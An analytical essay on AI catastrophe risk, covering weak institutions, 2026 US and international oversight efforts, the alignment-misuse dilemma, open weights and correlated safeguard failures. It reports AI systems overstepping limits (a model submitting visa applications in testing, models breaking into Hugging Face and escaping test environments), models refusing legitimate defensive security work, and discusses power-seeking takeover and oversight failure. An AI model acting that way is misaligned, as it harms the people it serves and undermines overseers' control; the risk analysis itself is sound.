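Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better technology cannot replace most of this work. They name three tasks that progress in machine learning is unlikely to accomplish alone: keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it, reaching an agreement between China and the United States that removes the loser's motive for a preventive war, and stopping competition from gradually transferring power to AI. These correspond closely to the routes of misuse, conflict and erosion. All three tasks depend on social responses, which need time for debate and enough openness for the public to judge what companies and governments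 are doing. A race reduces both the time and the openness, because rivals hurry and keep their ideas secret.

They concede that AI can help a little, since language models have already helped groups find common ground in political discussions. Technology can also make an institution's task easier. For example, reliable sensors in data centres might let two governments sign a treaty that neither would otherwise have trusted. But someone still has to negotiate the treaty and respond when a sensor detects a violation. Even misalignment, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat as the most technical of the risks, requires working institutions, because a perfect alignment method protects nobody from a company that doesn't use it.

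### Companies that oversee themselves

A company has the best information about its own models and usually the most expertise, but it lacks independence because the people who judge whether a model is safe work for the people who want to sell it. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without having kept the promise, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Anthropic also released itself from its own rule when it dropped its pause commitments.

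On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

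Both accounts could be partly true. A company has legitimate secrets, and stolen research could help a careless rival or a hostile state. But even a justified dismissal can make the remaining staff afraid to tell an evaluator about a problem. Outsiders could judge the dispute better if they knew exactly what the researchers had shared, and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches by employees who don't work on safety. At present, OpenAI is judging its own dispute. Clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators, and a right to appeal to someone outside the company, would protect real secrets and honest warnings better than trusting either side to act in good faith.

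The White House has tried to add some independent oversight. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, an external auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord adds that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

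The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to hire its auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

An auditor that the company hires is more independent than an employee, but it may still want the contract renewed. Accounting had this problem in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded by creating a separate board to inspect the auditors of public companies. AI auditing is now roughly where accounting was before that reform, except that accountants already had detailed standards to audit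 against.

### American law at the end of 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers the framework a good basis for a workable system but criticizes the order for not making it mandatory.

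The government soon showed it had other powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The American government is weak in an unusual way. It can act within days, but it has not published the rules it acts on. The White House says it completed the framework on 1 August, yet Conner found in October that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has sued to obtain the framework's contents, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. Its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive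 branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products.

Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, but the concern doesn't depend on its view of this administration. Developers can't build to a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because officials favoured its maker. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) similarly criticises the order for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. That discretion also makes the system fast. Giving officials more of it would add speed and authority but reduce accountability, and strong central control of AI is itself dangerous.

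Information reaches the government unevenly too. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The incident prompted the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force. By mid-October, the task force had told companies to report such behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

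Congress can write public rules but has been slow to do so. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a full House vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the same week that members had no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

By early December, three serious bills were under consideration, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

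| Bill | Who tests the models | Rules on release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Every advanced model needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards |

The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the original version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

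The SAFE AI Act would fill the most gaps. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency orders to halt a model, most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held across the industry, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to.

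Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes such laws more likely to pass, though Trump could still veto them. Even if all three bills became law, they would mainly help against misalignment and misuse. The provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe govern AI developers, so they would do little for an insurance office that has dismissed its last claims reviewer.

### International agreement

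One attempt at wider agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

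The shared alerts could help one company learn from another's accident. But the agreement can't restrain a race between the two leading AI powers because neither has joined it, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when to accept a test.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). That would be quick compared with the development of nuclear oversight. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, the agency began work in 1957, and the treaty that gave its inspectors much of their present role came more than a decade later.

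Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War and could do so again. They distinguish verification, which tells each side whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which makes cheating costly. Barnett and Scher propose building both in advance, as an "off switch" that would let governments stop dangerous AI development together if they chose to. They argue that people who disagree about whether to halt AI should still agree that humanity ought to be able to halt it. This is a reasonable argument for preparing, though the equipment alone wouldn't settle who gets to use it.

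### A cause in its own right

Weak institutions might be mostly a symptom of other drivers. Regulators fall behind because AI develops quickly, and governments hesitate to restrain their own companies because they fear losing a race. If speed and racing fully explained weak institutions, counting weak institutions as a separate driver would count those two causes twice.

Institutions can matter even when the rivalry stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma from which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start, a country gains 1 by racing rather than holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 if its rival races. Suppose inspectors catch a racing country with probability q, and a country that is caught loses F. The expected penalty is then qF, and if it is greater than 2, each country does better by holding back whatever the other does. With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 5, the expected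 penalty is 2.5, so neither races. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, the expected penalty is 0.5 and both race. Because the expected penalty is the product of the two numbers, deterrence requires both inspections and a penalty.

Dasdan (2026) explains in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that rivals who repeatedly face the same choice can keep cooperating if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating. On most of eight dimensions, Dasdan judges the conditions for such cooperation to be worse for AI than in the successful cases of nuclear, biological and chemical arms control. The paper's "Tragedy Index" also ranks transformative AI as harder to govern than climate change or nuclear weapons, but Dasdan assigned the underlying grades, so the ranking is better read as an informed opinion than as a measurement.

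The theory shows that institutions could be an independent cause. The simplest way to check whether they are is to look at when their weaknesses arose. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without any system of inspections, and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001. Nobody was racing to build advanced AI in either year, so the AI race can't explain this gap, which makes misuse harder to detect today. Congress had also debated a general privacy law for two decades before ChatGPT appeared without passing one.

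Institutions sometimes improve during a race. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963, while they were racing to build nuclear weapons. Intense competition evidently doesn't rule out crisis communication, at least after a bad enough scare.

Competition and weak oversight worked together in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing launched the plane in 2011 and had reason to hurry because of a new Airbus model. American regulators had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification under a programme that dated from 2005, so the weak oversight existed before this competitive pressure.

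For AI itself, the best evidence would come from a case where only one factor changed. If the leading companies slowed down together and lawmakers still passed nothing, speed would be a poor explanation for the lack of laws. The White House accord allows a weaker test. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, so researchers could compare how they and the signatories treat failed safety tests over the next year, since all of them face much the same competition. But the signatories may already have been different, so comparing each company before and after the accord would tell us more.

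The existing evidence suggests that weak institutions are partly a separate driver of catastrophe and partly a result of the AI race. Weak control of access and poor crisis communication have causes much older than the race, so they belong on the list of drivers. Weak company governance looks more like a result of racing, because companies tend to abandon promises when keeping them would mean losing their position, so it shouldn't be counted again as a separate driver.

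### Resilience as a common defence

Most of the institutions described so far try to prevent a particular danger. Societal resilience is the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks.

One resilience measure can work against several routes to catastrophe. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records will cope better with a cyberattack whether a criminal, a hostile state or a misaligned AI system launched it. Staff who practise working without computers also keep skills that would otherwise gradually erode. The hospital doesn't have to predict which danger will come. It also gives up no lead over rivals by preparing, so it needn't wait for them to agree, which makes resilience unusually well suited to a world with weak international institutions.

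The main objection to relying on resilience is that some attacks are much easier to launch than to withstand. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive technology for this reason, citing biological weapons. Mask stockpiles and faster vaccines would save many lives in a pandemic, but an attacker could release several pathogens at once. Resilience also depends on the shock ending so that recovery can begin, and it may not end if a misaligned system keeps adapting to whatever people do.

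Spare capacity also depends on institutions. Spare staff and equipment look like waste in every year without a disaster, so a hospital under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut them first. Someone has to require or fund the spare capacity, and check that it still exists.

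## Where lowering one risk raises another

Spare hospital capacity helps against several dangers at once, but some precautions reduce one danger while increasing another. A levee, for example, can protect one house by sending floodwater towards another. Alignment research may also involve this kind of tradeoff, because an AI system that reliably does what people want is also a better tool for people who want to do harm.

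### The alignment dilemma

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present this problem as a dilemma. Its premises are roughly these:

1. AGI would be capable enough to dominate humanity.
2. It will be either misaligned or aligned with some group of people.
3. Misaligned AGI would probably seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and would end up disempowering humanity.
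4. Aligned AGI would do what the people in control of it want.
5. Some of those people would use it to dominate everyone else.

If all five are true, catastrophe threatens whether or not alignment research succeeds.

The third premise is open to two objections. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals about as well as an extreme amount, and that seizing control has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that whether moderate power is enough depends on the goal. A system with the goal of having fun tonight needs only limited power, but one with the goal of maximising pleasure can always use more. For a far superior AGI, the drawbacks of seizing control might also be small.

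AGI might instead have no overriding goal, only habits triggered by different situations. But it would probably still be able to plan, since planning is useful, and training could reward power-seeking habits even if the system didn't plan to seek power. These replies show that takeover is a serious possibility, not that it is likely, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim no more. They grant that a misaligned system may be less dangerous if it has limited goals or runs on habits.

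The fifth premise would fail if AGI served everyone whose interests matter morally, because there would be nobody outside the group it served for it to harm. That is possible in principle, but the people who build AGI may not want it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first AGIs will take orders, partly because people in charge of AGI projects like power and partly because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values. Even if the builders did choose to make an AGI that served everyone, whoever later controlled it could use the same techniques to give it another goal.

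The second premise is too simple, since alignment comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a dictator's long plan. Another might be obedient enough to help with one devastating attack but misaligned enough to take over later. Alignment can also lapse if a system shares its owner's goals today but doesn't adopt the new ones when those goals change. The owner then can't rely on it for years of plotting, though it may become a takeover risk itself.

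Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore conclude that aligned AGI does not logically imply a high risk of misuse. Whether alignment raises that risk in practice depends on the technique and on who can use it.

### Techniques that help abusers

Companies commonly use people's ratings to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a poisoner as well as to a doctor. Training for harmlessness makes the model less useful to the poisoner, but a small amount of further training can undo that effect.

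Another technique, representation engineering, changes a model's internal representations. It can make the model more honest, for example, but can just as easily make it less honest. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) argues more generally that the better developers align a model with good values, the easier they may make it for an adversary to turn it towards bad ones. OpenAI did something like this by accident when it flipped a sign in the code for GPT-2.

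Developers also want *corrigible* systems, which let people correct them or shut them down. Corrigibility protects against a system with the wrong goals, but it could also let a thief who gained control of the system redirect it. Similarly, limiting an AGI's autonomy makes it less likely to take over, but an AGI with more autonomy could probably resist misuse if it wanted to.

Some safety techniques lower one risk without raising another. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which makes the model harder to trick into helping an attacker. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this promising, along with *AI control*, which tries to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment itself might reduce misuse if the most capable models had safeguards that nobody could remove.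 Nobody has yet built such safeguards for downloadable models.

*AI-enabled coups*, a post about the report of the same name, points out that audits for secret loyalties also help against both dangers. The trade-off seems strongest for techniques that give people fine control over a model's behaviour, and weakest for those that reveal what a model is doing or limit the damage it can do.

### What the trade-off does to the total

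Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 20% chance of a misuse catastrophe and no chance of a misaligned takeover. If it fails, there is a 20% chance of a takeover and no chance of a misuse catastrophe, because nobody can control the AI well enough to carry one out. Each route then has a 10% chance overall. Since the two can't both happen, the chance of at least one is 20%, compared with 19% if they were independent.

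If two independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% probability, they coincide only 1% of the time, so ruling out any overlap raises the total risk by only one point, from 19% to 20%. Complete overlap would lower it by nine points, to 10%. In general, for two routes with the same probability p of no more than 50%, ruling out overlap adds p² to the independent total, while complete overlap subtracts p − p². For four routes at 10%, negative dependence can add at most about 6 points to the independent total, while positive dependence can subtract up to about 24.

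A forecaster who ignores negative links will therefore usually make a smaller error than one who ignores shared drivers, but only while each route is fairly unlikely. If two independent routes each have a 50% probability, the chance of at least one occurring is 75%. Negative links could raise that figure by up to 25 points, and shared drivers could lower it by as much.

The negative link matters much more to someone deciding what to work on. Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds, m the chance of a misuse catastrophe if it does, and t the chance of a takeover if it doesn't. Then:

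P(at least one) = a × m + (1 − a) × t

Raising *a* lowers the total risk only if *m* is smaller than *t*. In the example both are 20%, so better alignment changes which kind of catastrophe is more likely without changing the total risk. If *m* were 5% and *t* stayed at 20%, raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% would cut the total risk from 12.5% to 8%. If *m* were 30%, the same progress would raise the total risk from 25% to 28%.

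Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the trade-off is enough reason to give up on alignment, and the formula supports them. A government can lower m with better security and laws, which makes every gain in alignment worth more. The formula exaggerates the conflict between the two routes, because someone could use a weaker AI system to make a pathogen years before anyone knows whether AGI will be aligned.

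### One project or many

Merging all AGI development into one project would end the race between its former members. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) make an economic case for fewer developers in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the chance that AGI brings disaster rises.

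When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A disaster would hurt a firm just as much if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes this situation more dangerous, but can make AGI safer when there are few firms. Dziuda therefore says in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that the answer can be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

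Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would need a government chain of command, much as nuclear weapons do.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues against merging Western AGI projects. A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing, including secret loyalties in its models. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world. Its founders could add checks and balances, but the project could later abandon them, whereas competition doesn't depend on the leader's consent.

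A merger might not reduce racing overall. China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But if pooling computing power gave the United States a longer lead, it could slow down later without losing that lead. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively guess that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they warn against confidence in either direction.

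The two sides are partly considering different risks. The economic model covers disasters caused by unsafe development but leaves out what the last remaining developer might do with its power. It supports a merger as a remedy for misalignment, while Hadshar and Davidson's strongest objection concerns misuse. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, grants that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. The design of a centralised project also matters, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure one could damage national security more than having no project.

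Lowering one misuse risk can raise another, and one overall figure for misuse would hide this trade-off. A single project keeps AI away from terrorists but gives its own leaders more power. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* finds the same conflict in surveillance. A government may need to watch people closely to stop a terrorist from using AI to build a weapon, and may then keep the surveillance for other purposes.

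### Open model weights

Publishing a model's weights has roughly the opposite effect, since it spreads power but also gives abusers access. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from July 2026, argues that relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Nvidia sells the chips, so it benefits when more organisations run their own models, but others without that interest agree. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for openness, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work on frontier AI.

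The case for caution is that developers can't control copies of a model once they release it openly. *Media Monitor* reports that Anthropic described GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, as a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Z.ai helped write *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which acknowledges that users can remove a published model's safeguards, and so sets stricter conditions for releasing open models than closed ones. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release increases, because they found no substantial evidence that it does so.

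Closed models can also hinder defence. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators asked two of Anthropic's closed models for help. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking. These safeguards against misuse therefore slowed the response to AI systems that had escaped their test environment.

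The two camps are closer than the public argument suggests. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes banning them. He worries most about authoritarian governments having powerful models, which they could use whether or not anyone published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends a mix of open and closed models, since publishing some might enable serious misuse while keeping others closed might concentrate power.

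However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can accumulate when release decisions are made case by case, based on each model's marginal risk (how much its release adds to existing dangers). If each of ten releases raised the risk of misuse by 10%, the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That lag gives defenders only a few months to prepare before a new capability reaches everyone. It also weakens the case for openness as a check on power, because an open model that is six months behind can restrain a would-be dictator only if seizing control takes longer than six months.

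### Slower growth and longer rivalry

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants governments to stop the development of more advanced AI, because self-improving systems inside the leading companies pose a greater threat than anything now available for download. The author works for a company that serves open models, and notes that such a halt wouldn't require banning them.

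People who worry mainly about misuse can favour building AGI quickly. *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns* explains that a laboratory that considers itself responsible has a reason to race towards an AGI powerful enough to defend the world against abusers. But that race is among the worst options for someone who expects alignment to take a long time. Aschenbrenner also favours speed, because he wants democracies to win the race against authoritarian powers.

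A delay gives researchers more time, but it may also prolong a dangerous rivalry. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of ending in takeover if it arrives in five years, and 10% if it arrives in ten. Until then, there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic war over AI. The total chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.8, or 23.9%, for the early arrival and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.9, or 18.6%, for the late one, so waiting is safer. If the chance of war is 3% a year, the totals are 31.3% and 33.6%, and waiting is slightly worse. The two options are equally risky when the chance of war is about 2.3% a year.

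This calculation assumes that the rivalry ends when AGI arrives and is equally dangerous every year until then, but either assumption could be wrong. A slowdown that rivals negotiated and could verify would probably reduce the risk of war, while a country that slowed down alone might only lose its lead. Rapid growth in AI capability can also create the fear that leads to war. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that faster growth makes it more likely that the first project to build AGI will decide what happens to the rest of the world.

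A longer transition would also mean more years of people relying on AI before they have settled how to keep control of it. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, early research suggests that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking and makes people trust results without enough scrutiny. But the danger comes from how people use AI, and slower growth also gives them time to change that. So the case that delay worsens gradual erosion is weaker than the case that it prolongs rivalry.

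### When the first catastrophe prevents the others

Routes can also exclude each other through *pre-emption*, where the first catastrophe removes the conditions for the rest. Extinction pre-empts every other route. Once a misaligned system has seized power, people have no decisions left to hand over gradually, and a dictator who controls the whole world has no rival states to fight.

Smaller catastrophes do less to prevent later ones. A pandemic that killed 100 million people would leave AI companies in business, and survivors might either restrict AI or rush to build it for protection. A war that destroyed the chip factories could delay AGI for years, but the survivors might be more fearful and less careful when they resumed work on it.

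Pre-emption can hide a shared cause. In the earlier example, alignment has a 50% chance of success. Suppose the race between developers is equally likely to be intense or calm, and that the chance of a misuse catastrophe after success and the chance of a takeover after failure are both 30% in an intense race and 10% in a calm one. An intense race then triples the risk from each route, but the two catastrophes can't both occur. A shared driver lowers the total risk only by making catastrophes coincide, so the total here is still 20%.

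Pre-emption changes how the total risk is divided among the routes, but not the chance of at least one catastrophe. In the moderate common-cause model, that chance was 26.1%, so if four routes were equally likely to come first, each would be the actual cause in about 6.5% of futures. A forecaster who combined those four figures as if they were independent would get a total of about 23.6%, which is too low.

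Some forecasts already divide the risk in this way. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* starts with the chance of any AGI-related catastrophe and then separates out the share that involves a loss of control. Martin describes a 2019 survey in which researchers assigned probabilities to five kinds of AI catastrophe and an "other" category, which received a median of 20%. When shares must add up to 100%, raising one lowers another, so a negative relation between them may come from the questionnaire rather than from the risks themselves. The respondents were also unsure, with a median confidence of two out of seven.

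### The sign of each effect

Most conditions that affect several routes make all of them more likely or all of them less likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term *uniform improvements* for measures that lower the risk from both misalignment and misuse. Their examples are mostly social: less racing, outside risk assessments, clear liability and checks on who buys computing power. Purely technical measures more often lower one risk while raising the other.

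In the table, + means a condition raises the risk, − means it lowers the risk, ± means it has effects in both directions, and ? means the direction is unclear. "Measured" means only that somebody has measured a step in the mechanism, such as how often people miss an agent's dangerous commands, how often auditors miss a secret loyalty, or how quickly the cost of training a given model falls. Nobody has measured an effect on the probability of catastrophe.

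| Condition | Misalignment | Misuse | Multipolar conflict | Gradual erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | + argued | + argued | + argued | + argued |
| Fast capability growth | + argued | + measured | + argued | + argued, weak |
| Opacity | + measured | + measured | ± argued | + argued |
| Delegation | + measured | + argued | + argued, weak | + measured |
| Weak institutions | + argued | + argued | + argued | + argued |
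| Better alignment | − argued | + argued | + argued | ? argued |
| A single dominant project | ± argued | ± argued | + argued | ? |
| Open model weights | ? argued | + measured for outsiders, − argued for those in power | ? | ? |

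## Safeguards that fail together

When two routes to catastrophe tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than if they were independent. The same kind of overlap between the failures of two safeguards raises the chance that both fail. A shared driver can therefore make a long list of dangers less alarming than it looks and a long list of protections less reassuring.

Li illustrates the size of both effects with a security agent that has two stages. Each stage fails 5% of the time, and their failures have a correlation of about 0.30.

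| | Independent | Correlated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one happens | 9.75% | 8.33% | 15% lower |
| Both happen | 0.25% | 1.67% | 6.7 times as high |

The correlation changes both rows by 1.42 points. The first falls by about a seventh, from 9.75% to 8.33%, while the second rises from 0.25% to 1.67%, more than six times its original value.

The relevant row depends on how a system can fail. Li's security agents fail if they get either of two stages wrong, so correlated mistakes help them a little. Two smoke alarms fail to wake a family only if neither sounds, but one power cut can disable both if they share an electrical circuit.

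Association, the condition under which the chance of at least one event can't exceed its value under independence, also sets a minimum for the chance that all of them happen:

P(all of them) ≥ p1 × … × pn

Even when every pair of events is positively correlated, all of them can happen together less often than if they were independent. In Li's two cases, three events each have a 50% chance, and all three happen together 4% of the time in one case and 27% in the other, compared with 12.5% for independent events. An engineer who tested safeguards only in pairs could not tell which case she was in.

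### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason compared protections against accidents to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Engineers call the strategy of using several layers of protection *defence in depth*. A nuclear power station, for example, has monitoring systems and emergency plans as well as reliable equipment. AI companies have adopted the strategy too, and OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles.

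Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail together. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the risk is 10%, which is worse than with the single safeguard.

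Even a rare shared cause can undo most of the benefit of having many safeguards. Suppose a condition that defeats all ten safeguards has a 1% chance of occurring, and that they otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, which is 100 million times what it would be if every failure were independent. An eleventh safeguard would barely help if the same condition defeated it too.

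### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity's prospects over the next few thousand years. They describe four layers, any one of which would save humanity from destruction by AI. Destruction here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | A main obstacle |
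|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Rapid progress, backed by money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI | A race that no single participant can stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity | Competition with people for resources and control |
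| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI systems that would destroy humanity | Fallible people and equipment |

The obstacle to oversight is serious because oversight has to keep working for a long time. A 0.1% chance of failure each year, independent from year to year, becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand years.

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The risk of destruction is 6.25% if every layer has a 50% chance of working, about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They think the 90% figure is unreasonably optimistic and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% would still need to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to get the risk down to 5%.

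They also claim that the obstacles to each story are "structurally independent" of the obstacles to the others. Their calculation doesn't depend on this claim, because they estimate each probability assuming the earlier layers have failed. But anyone who believes it may estimate each layer's chance of failure separately and multiply the results, which is a mistake if the failures are linked.

Cappelen and colleagues' own account gives reasons to think the four stories are linked. The incentive to build more powerful AI is one of the obstacles to all four. It motivates funding for research that could overcome scientific barriers, and it makes a ban hard to agree on. It would also lead a company that had built an AI system with no interest in people to go back to work on one it could exploit, and it would tempt a company with perfect control of its system to trade a little control for a lot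 more power. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that the obstacles to alignment and oversight partly overlap, since an AI system in conflict with people is harder to control.

One safeguard can also weaken another by working well. In one scenario, set in 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

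### Grossi's objection and the published replies

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that the layers depend on one another, which raises the risk. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose such methods account for half of oversight's 50% chance of success. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working if alignment fails, which raises the overall risk of destruction from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. If oversight methods divide equally into those that need aligned AI, those that need a research ban and those that need neither, the risk is about 10.4%.

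Grossi gets these figures by treating possibilities he can't rank as equally likely, a rule he acknowledges is controversial. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed. AI overseers might still be useful in that case, since a weaker system without dangerous goals could catch a stronger one. The objection works best against a reader who has picked 50% for each layer without asking how earlier failures would affect later layers.

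A failed attempt to establish one layer could also damage the next. In Grossi's example, an accident leads governments to cut funding for AI research. A powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have only outdated methods for controlling it.

Grossi contrasts these layers with the defences against Covid-19. Governments closed borders, households sent one person out to shop, and individuals washed their hands. If a government kept its borders open, people could still wash their hands. AI safeguards often lack this separation. One company may train a model, test it, monitor it and decide when to release it, so a single decision to hurry can weaken several layers.

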